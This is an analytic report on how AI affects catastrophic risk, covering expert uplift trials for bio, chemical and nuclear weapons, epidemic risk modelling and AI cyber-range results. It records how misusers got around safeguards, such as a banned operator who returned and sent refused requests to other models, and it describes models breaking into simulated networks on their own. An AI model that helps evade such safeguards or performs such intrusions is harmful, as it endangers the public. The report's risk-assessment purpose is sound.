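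Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if a score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale. The rise had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans.

| Weapon | Material uplift | AI help rated as expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 11% |
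| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | Not part of the task |

The chances are for plans made with AI help, and each is the lowest of the averages from different sets of expert ratings. Only radiological planning showed material uplift, and biology showed the least. The developers then retrained the model and updated its filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

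This is not a ranking of danger, because a hundred casualties is far below the thousands of deaths that make misuse catastrophic, and contamination doesn't spread from city to city the way a contagious disease can. The percentages are experts' guesses about written plans that nobody carried out.

There is even less evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic had three chemistry experts rate Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026. Two found its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero, the score for information no better than a textbook or a simple web search. The average score means very little because there were only three raters and they disagreed so much.

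### Trained biologists

To evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology but no background in weapons or biodefence to write a complete protocol for making a virus in 16 hours. The virus was difficult to produce but already described in the scientific literature. Graders checked each protocol at 18 critical points, where any mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

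The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Five attempts by the model alone averaged 4.0, so the biologists don't seem to have added much.

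The groups were small, so some of the gap between 6.6 and 4.3 may be noise. In an earlier trial, users of Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than users of the newer model, but they had four days instead of three to spend their 16 hours. Either chance or the change in timetable could have made the newer model look worse.

Because of how capable its new model was, Anthropic released it in two versions in June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology.

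Anthropic sets two thresholds for this danger, based on who receives the help. The lower one is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic can't say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 meets this threshold, so it treats the model as if it does. The higher one is for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not meet it.

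Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, and none rated it as equal to a world-leading expert. They considered the attack scenarios they developed with it largely feasible. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a biological agent with the model, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The model sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as if they were established figures. Users who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch these errors, while other users went on to rely on them.

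A defensive exercise had a less reassuring result. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams is a small sample, but if the same holds for planning an attack, many more people could do a specialist's work with a model's help than there are specialists.

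AI can also improve experts' results in the laboratory. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, had GPT-5 refine a standard method of copying DNA over several rounds of experiments, and the method became 79 times as efficient. Copying DNA is one step in a longer process, so a whole project would not go 79 times faster. No published trial appears to compare experts with and without AI in a laboratory.

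### AI-designed viruses

Biological design tools could also make it possible to create a pathogen worse than any in nature. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had made working viruses from complete genomes written by an AI model. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria, and the researchers used a well-studied natural one as a template. Of roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 worked. The model's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.

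General-purpose models have since become good at related work. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, gave Claude Mythos Preview an RNA design problem that 57 people from the top of the field's US job market had also attempted. It was the first model to come close to the leading experts at both predicting what a sequence would do and designing better ones. The companies also tested how well Mythos 5.1 could predict the properties of new outer shells for a virus used in gene therapy.

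This is still far from designing a pandemic. Researchers can try hundreds of bacteriophages on dishes of bacteria and keep the few that work. Nobody has a comparable way to test whether a new virus would spread between people, and results in animals don't reliably predict it. Modifying an existing pathogen requires a less advanced design tool than inventing one, but it still takes a capable laboratory, so states and trained scientists are more likely to manage it than lone amateurs.

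### What developers have seen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how some scientists were actually using Claude, whereas trials measure what people could do with AI. It presents five cases without naming the countries or institutions.

One involved a grant application for experiments to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests, and the company banned the accounts. The operator of the service behind those accounts returned within days. The service then sent other developers' models the requests that Claude would refuse, and used Claude for editorial help with the research papers.

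In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on the stronger models limited the researcher to two of the weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. In a third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to write a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The proposed research aimed to weaken a virus, and the classifier did not block it. The remaining projects, on venoms and toxins with possible medical uses, also went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were professionals doing new research.

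The word "blocked", used in many headlines, is therefore only partly accurate, and "bioweapons programme" is even less so. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said of the mosquito-borne virus, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read Anthropic's findings before publication, went much further and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers".

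The published facts don't support Weber's wording. In all five cases, people used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so even a vaccine researcher there would have had to hide to use it. Concealment is therefore weak evidence of a weapon. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the military institute, or for a toxin researcher's instruction to keep the molecules' identities vague in progress reports to a national programme. But governments also keep defensive and commercial research secret. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

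### Novices or experts?

People who worry most about novices argue that very few people have both the skill and the wish to cause an epidemic, and that AI could lower the skill barrier for millions at once. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped users most in the fields they knew least, although one of them warned that people are also worst at spotting errors in those fields.

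The opposing view is that a little help matters more for experts, because they are already close to being able to carry out an attack. They can ask precise questions, recognise a bad answer and act on a good one. OpenAI's GPT-4 evaluation slightly supports this view. On a ten-point scale, AI raised accuracy by 0.88 points for people with doctorates and 0.25 points for students, though neither gain was statistically significant.

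An invented example shows why the dispute depends on how much AI helps novices. Suppose 100 novices and one expert try to start an epidemic. Without AI, each novice has a 0.01 percent chance of success and the expert has a 5 percent chance, which makes 0.01 expected successes from the novices and 0.05 from the expert. If AI makes the novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it adds 0.0042 expected successes. Raising the expert's chance by a tenth, to 5.5 percent, adds 0.005. With uplift as modest as Active Site's estimate, helping the one expert therefore adds more than helping all the novices. If AI made the novices ten times as likely to succeed, it would add 0.09, far more than its help to the expert.

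Nobody knows how many people attempt biological attacks or how likely they are to succeed without AI, and existing trials leave it uncertain how much AI improves their chances. Active Site's trial gives direct evidence about novices' laboratory skills, but it can't rule out a large effect from newer models. Anthropic's protocol trial gives evidence about trained biologists, but only about what they can write down. Anthropic's five cases show that professionals want to use these models enough to break the rules. The cases don't show how many novices tried and gave up, and they don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers, where no developer monitors use.

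## From an AI system's abilities to expected deaths: estimates for biological attacks

A laboratory trial such as Active Site's measures one step of an attack. To turn its result into a number of deaths, analysts must also estimate how many people would try, what else could stop them and how far an epidemic would spread. Analysts have plenty of historical data on epidemics but very little on attackers.

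### Few attackers and fewer successes

No terrorist is publicly known to have started an epidemic. Biological terrorism of every kind killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Five of the nine died from the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 17 other people. The FBI's suspect was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher. Investigators concluded, as Chin notes, that the sender had highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and the expertise to use it, which would leave such an attacker with little need for a chatbot.

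By one estimate, the sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Several attempts to make biological weapons failed before it turned to the nerve gas it used in Tokyo. Its history suggests that a rich and determined group can lack the necessary skill, which AI might provide. It also shows that some people do want mass death, though they are rare.

One study found 14 cases in the twentieth century in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon, and in eight of those cases they acquired one. A separate database lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, ten of them successful. Such records miss abandoned plots and plots the police never announced. Public reports of ricin cases in the United States, for example, come to about one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year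 intend to use the poison.

### Righetti's model

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the evidence at the time did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. It called for researchers to analyse the whole chain of an attack, including materials, skills and facilities, rather than only test an AI model's biological abilities. Righetti tries to do this in his model for one kind of attacker, the "lone wolf", which he defines as one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

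The model multiplies six numbers:

expected annual deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with the education in question and enough money.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, including the police.
- R is the share of the people who are able to do all this who would try in a given year.
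- E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.
- D is the number of people the epidemic would then kill.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. An arrow in the table marks a number that changes in his main AI scenario. The last row gives the product of his rounded figures.

| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
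| People with enough money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome other obstacles (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million able to (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per 1,000 years | 6 → 12 | 1.6 → 34 | 0.5 → 10 |

Without the AI, the three groups together carry out about eight attacks per 1,000 years. Righetti gives each attack only a 20 percent chance of becoming an epidemic, because the virus might not spread well among people today, the attacker might choose badly, or health authorities might contain it. That makes 1.6 epidemics per 1,000 years, or about a 0.16 percent chance each year. His own figure, from a computer simulation, is 0.15 percent.

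Some of these inputs have better support than others. US statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world, give a fair idea of A. For L, Righetti drew on an earlier panel's estimate that novices have at most a 5 percent chance, and on a survey whose answers spanned several orders of magnitude. For O, he looked at cases as loosely related as 23 sophisticated heists, five of which failed, and 32 plots against US presidents, two of which injured their target. He then raised the figure because someone skilled and patient enough to make a virus is probably better than average at the other steps.

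Righetti guesses that of would-be attackers who put in a month's work, about a third would last three months and 8 percent would last a year. He based this mainly on past terrorist plots, and checked it against how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. In the survey, most of the graduates' successes came from people willing to work for at least a year. An AI system that helped only the most patient people would therefore add few attackers. To change the total much, a system would have to make success possible within three to six months, before most people give up.

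### What AI adds

In Righetti's main scenario, AI passes two tests. In a three-month trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams that used only the internet in an earlier study. Active Site's shorter and easier trial found no sign of an effect that large from mid-2025 models.

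If AI passed both tests and nobody took further precautions, the simulated chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent a year to about 1.0 percent, and expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. The 90 percent range for deaths is 146 to 35,000 without the AI and 1,200 to 305,000 with it, so in both cases the upper bound is more than 200 times the lower bound. Righetti puts the cost of the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a US government value of roughly $8.75 million per life.

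In another scenario, AI or another technology also helps people find more dangerous viruses. The chance of an epidemic rises only slightly further, to 1.3 percent a year, but expected deaths reach 52,000, mainly because each epidemic is deadlier.

### Why 0.15 percent of 2.5 million is not 2,000

Righetti puts D at 2.5 million deaths, and 0.15 percent of that is 3,750. He reports about 2,000 instead because the two figures are different kinds of average.

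The 2.5 million is a mean, and a few enormous epidemics pull it up. Righetti's range for D runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If D follows a lognormal curve, the lopsided shape he uses for most of his inputs, its median is about 1 million, so half of the possible epidemics kill fewer people than that. The 2,000 is also a median, the middle result of 100,000 computer runs that each multiplied together a random value from every input's range. Multiplying 0.15 percent by the median epidemic gives 1,500, which is much closer to 2,000.

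Righetti's headline figures are medians, which are a poor guide for comparing dangers by expected deaths because they give no extra weight to the worst outcomes. If the simulated results also follow a lognormal curve, their mean is about four times their median, which would put the baseline at about 8,000 deaths a year and the AI scenario at nearly 60,000. The headline figures therefore understate expected deaths in the usual sense (the mean), even if all his inputs are correct.

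The mean depends on a few very large epidemics. Most of the sources Righetti used imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### Which number drives the result

If AI raised the graduates' laboratory success from 1 to 11 percent and changed nothing else, the rounded figures in the table would give a 0.47 percent yearly chance of an epidemic, about three times the baseline. The chance rises much less than elevenfold because the biologists account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks in the baseline. Graduates are the largest group of trained people and far outnumber biologists, but Righetti thinks a capable biologist is ten times as likely to try an attack as a capable graduate.

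Adding the laboratory gains for the other two groups brings the chance to 0.69 percent. The rest of the rise, to about 1.1 percent, comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many novices per million would try once they knew AI could help them. Almost half of the total increase depends on this guess about motivation, which a laboratory trial can't test. Righetti leaves O unchanged because he expects AI's help with planning attacks to cancel out the lower average ability of the additional people who reach that stage.

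In his simulations, ability and intent interact strongly. If the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10 percent and everything else stays fixed, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the number willing to try rises, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

Six specialists and five superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and entered their own figures. In their median estimates, AI raised the chance of an epidemic from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Among the specialists alone, expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000, a much smaller effect of AI than Righetti estimated. Some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. All the reviewers had read a draft with his estimates and reasoning, which probably pulled their answers towards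 his, so the similar medians are only weak support for the model.

### Asking for the answer directly

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They asked for an overall judgement instead of building one up from its parts.

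The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, and at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, these medians imply at least 300 expected deaths a year, or at least 1,500 if AI matched the virologists.

The researchers then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched the top team, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. It is doubtful that the risk was therefore already 1.5 percent, as a literal reading of the forecasts implies. Participants who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s may have imagined AI that was also better at many other things, and o3 passed without those other improvements.

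The survey also covered safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. With two kinds of precaution in place, the figure fell to 0.4 percent, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. The Forecasting Research Institute describes them as follows:

- The most capable models are not open-weight, and they have protection against "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.
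- Major economies legally require synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what customers order and who the customers are.

The 0.4 percent figure is a forecast that assumes the world has adopted both measures, and nobody has measured the effect. Most of the benefit could disappear if a comparably capable model were open-weight, or if a major economy didn't enforce screening.

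These experts also seem to think that laboratory ability matters less than Righetti's model implies. They expected the risk to rise by about one percentage point if half of all non-experts could make the virus. Righetti gets nearly the same rise when only 11 percent of science graduates can make it. However, the two estimates cover different events, because his includes smaller epidemics and theirs includes attackers other than lone wolves.

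### How well the forecasters did

Active Site's trial offered a rare chance to check this kind of judgement against a result. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
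| Superforecasters (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people overestimated the novices and greatly overestimated the AI. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

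The forecasters in the 2025 survey had made the opposite mistake by expecting AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. Because experts expected AI's knowledge too late and its help with lab work too early, moving all their forecasts in the same direction would not correct them.

After learning the result, 65 people answered a second survey, and their median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues defined such an outbreak as one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and they counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

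The starting figure was 0.3 percent, even though o3 had already passed the test that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5 percent. The fivefold increase did not show up, although the comparison is rough because the two surveys involved different groups. The middle half of the first answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, after participants had seen the trial's result and each other's forecasts. They may have learned something, or only moved towards the group.

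If a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the same people's median estimate of the risk would change to 0.7 percent. They did not expect such a result soon. They predicted that 7 percent of novices would succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030.

### Too little data, or too little intent?

The historical record is too short to settle which estimate is right. The chance of fifty years without an epidemic attack would have been 93 percent if the true risk were 0.15 percent a year and 61 percent if it were 1 percent, so the absence of an attack only weakly favors the lower estimate.

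Other risk modellers have run into the same problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines risk as the number of attacks a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm done. For biology, it develops only the chance of success and assigns no values to the other two. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) judges it infeasible to calculate risk directly from test scores, and relies on repeated rounds of expert estimates instead. Language models can imitate such experts cheaply, but human experts disagree so much that the standard for judging the imitations is uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that checking any of these estimates against reality is an unsolved problem.

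Intent is the hardest part to estimate. Righetti found about two cases in thirty years in which a science graduate might have pursued an epidemic weapon, from which he estimates about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. He also uses attempts to assassinate US presidents, which he puts at 32 per 400 million people-years, or about 0.1 per million. That denominator looks far too small, because the United States has had more than 200 million people for most of the period since the Second World War. This gives over 15 billion people-years, and a rate of roughly 0.002 per million. Correcting it would weaken the case for his higher values of R, but some of the experts he surveyed gave rates so high that he suspected they had misread the question. Because the model multiplies its inputs, making R ten times smaller for every group would cut the baseline from 0.15 to 0.015 percent.

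How much AI increases the risk depends partly on why biological attacks are so rare. The usual explanation is that they are difficult, in which case AI that makes them easier removes the main protection. But a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at a US nuclear weapons laboratory (CGSR, 2026) finds "no good explanation" for the near-total absence of biological attacks, and observes that technical barriers seem low. Attackers may prefer bombs or chemicals, or the taboo against using disease as a weapon may be stronger than people assume. If so, AI would remove a barrier that was not stopping many people, and the increase in risk could be much smaller than Righetti's estimate. The failures of one sect, Aum Shinrikyo, are limited evidence that difficulty does matter for at least some attackers.

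### The attackers left out

Righetti treats his estimate as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI, because it covers only lone wolves and contagious viruses. He chose lone wolves because novices have the most to gain from AI, and contagious viruses because epidemics can kill the most people. Other attacks could also kill many people. In 1993, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Righetti thinks only a group with considerable resources could carry out such an attack.

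Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson argue in Time that AI companies and others in the field are "overly focused" on a lone terrorist using a virus and pay much less attention to every other scenario. Mauroni, a sceptic, welcomed their article in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* as a change from the usual warnings about home-made pandemics.

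States are the largest omission. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion on biological weapons and the United States $700 million, compared with about $80 million for Iraq and $30 million for South Africa. A government with such a programme already employs the experts an AI system would replace, so its relative gain from AI may be small. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, private data and automated laboratories. Righetti's method of multiplying a small share of willing people by a large population would be a poor way to estimate the risk from states, because there are fewer than 200 of them and a few leaders decide whether each one builds such a weapon. The review also treats insiders as a separate danger, because they can bypass the checks that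 would stop an outsider.

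## Cyberattacks on infrastructure

Criminals and governments carry out huge numbers of cyberattacks every year, whereas analysts have to guess how many people would ever try a biological attack. No cyberattack is known to have killed thousands of people or done $100 billion of damage. It is unclear how likely one is to become a catastrophe, and how much AI changes that.

### What would make an attack catastrophic

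An attack on one company is rarely a disaster for anyone else, because its customers can go elsewhere. A catastrophe would need many systems to fail together. Suppose ten power companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is 1 in 10^20. If all ten use the same control software and a flaw in it causes the failure, the chance could be close to 1 percent. Many organizations use the same software. In July 2024, an accidental fault in an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in several countries.

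How long repairs take matters as much as how far an attack spreads. Engineers had most of those computers working again within about a week. Physical damage takes longer to repair, because manufacturers build large electrical transformers to order and a replacement can take a year or more. Hospitals usually have only enough generator fuel for a few days, and water pumps, telephones and card payments also need electricity. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, the first confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack. Staff restored power within about six hours by operating the equipment by hand, which may not be possible on more automated grids.

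Even a long infrastructure failure may kill fewer people than expected. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to more than four million Texan homes, some of them for days. The state counted 246 deaths, and some independent estimates were several times higher. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates that attacks on hospitals with ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, killed 42 to 67 American Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021.

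### Losses so far and losses that insurers imagine

The most expensive known cyberattack is NotPetya. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers.

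An attack in February 2024 affected essential services more directly. Criminals disabled Change Healthcare, which processes payments and insurance claims for much of American medicine. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, put the cost for that year at about $3.1 billion. Of the hospitals surveyed by the American Hospital Association, 74 percent said the attack directly affected patient care.

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and researchers at Cambridge have studied what a much larger attack might cost. In a 2015 scenario, malicious software damages generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. A 2023 scenario involves an attack on a major payments system.

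| Event | Status | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Happened | $3.1 billion, to the parent company alone |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Happened | $10 billion |
| Blackout in the north-eastern United States | Imagined | $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the worst version |
| Attack on a payments system | Imagined | $3.5 trillion over five years; $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity |

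NotPetya did about a tenth of the damage that would count as catastrophic, and the payments scenario would cost 350 times as much as NotPetya did. The comparison is rough, because Lloyd's counts lost output across the whole economy, while the NotPetya figure mostly covers the victims' own losses. Lloyd's also sells insurance against such events. Still, the gap is too wide to bridge by extrapolating from past attacks.

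### Estimating losses without precedent

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this problem. The paper covers advanced AI in general, but the method suits cyberattacks because insurers already price cyber risk. It sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on history alone in effect gives the last two groups a probability of zero.

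Under one proposal, a team writes detailed disaster scenarios, including what caused each disaster and what might have limited it. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how often each event would occur and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the teams then repeat the exercise to identify events they hadn't imagined before. American terrorism insurance already works a little like this. In one official exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack has ever happened.

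The simplest version of their mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If events arrive independently at an average rate of λ per year, and the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many there are, then

expected annual loss = λ × average loss per event

Suppose an attack the size of NotPetya happens once every ten years. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. Now add the payments scenario, and suppose the underwriters think it would happen once in 200 years. It contributes $17.5 billion a year, or 95 percent of the new total. Even at once in 2,000 years it would contribute $1.75 billion a year, more than the $1 billion a year from attacks the size of NotPetya. (The rates are invented, but the losses are the ones above.)

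The underwriters' rates are the weak point, because underwriters have no past claims to base them on. Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less probable, so its writers may overestimate its probability. This is a good reason to keep the two teams independent, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend. The assumption that events are independent also fits cyberattacks poorly, since one newly discovered flaw can lead to hundreds of attacks in a week. However often the teams repeat the exercise, the total omits events that nobody has imagined, a limitation that Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge their method can't remove.

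### What AI systems can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for its hardest range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI followed many standard defensive practices in building Zero Energy and, unlike in its earlier ranges, did not deliberately leave a weak route in.

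OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Given only an objective, the models ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its ranges before.

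The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching it and responding.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
- One of Windows's built-in protections was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
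- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The network's small size also made the attack harder in one respect, because it left fewer ways in. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate above about 78 percent, but only on this one network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or a human partner could improve it. AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

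Some real operators are not much better protected than a target with no active defenders. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported on authorised break-ins at two critical infrastructure organisations. Its testers gained high-level control at both, and only one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion (The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026)).

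Zero Energy does not contain a power station, despite its name. AISI's closest test to an attack on infrastructure is Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview solved it in three of ten attempts in May 2026. Keeping a region's power off for weeks would be much harder than getting into such a system, and no public test appears to measure whether models can do it. Models do less well on some other targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on none in the hardest tier.

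OpenAI gives the public a version with safeguards and reserves a more permissive one for approved security professionals. Those limits matter less once an open-weight model is equally good. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about seven months on AISI's ranges. If that lag holds, by mid-2027 anyone could download a model that can solve Zero Energy. AISI considers the seven-month figure weak evidence because it comes from few scenarios.

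### What attackers do with AI

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered, a later and more dangerous stage of an attack.

Anthropic gave each account a risk score. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The company also chose accounts it knew a lot about, so they are not a random sample of attackers. An account could score highly without having harmed anyone. The highest score went to a group that used Claude to run most of an espionage campaign and got into government and critical infrastructure targets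 in several countries. The group stood out because it handed so much of the work over to the AI, while using no wider a range of techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts.

The cyber section of Anthropic's September 2026 report covers later cases. Russian-linked spies had AI agents check whether security products could detect their tools and rebuild the ones that were detected. Criminals who broke into one software provider took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 political and media organisations and got into at least 14. Extortionists targeting an energy company claimed they could control customers' home electric car chargers. That case came closest to an attack on physical infrastructure, while the others involved spying, data theft and extortion.

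None of the attackers needed a technique new to defenders. AI made familiar methods faster and less laborious, so one person could do what had previously taken a team. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. Humans directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so more automation did not always mean more damage. Anthropic found none of this cyber activity on its Mythos-class models, so the cases show what people managed with weaker ones.

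Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has a wider view of attacks than any one developer, warned in early November 2026 of an unprecedented rise in incidents. More flaws were being discovered, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number attackers exploited (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, all of which exploited known kinds of weakness (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements are compatible, because some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

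### Defence against attack

The same abilities help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives software companies and open-source projects access to Mythos to search important software for flaws. By 2 November Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

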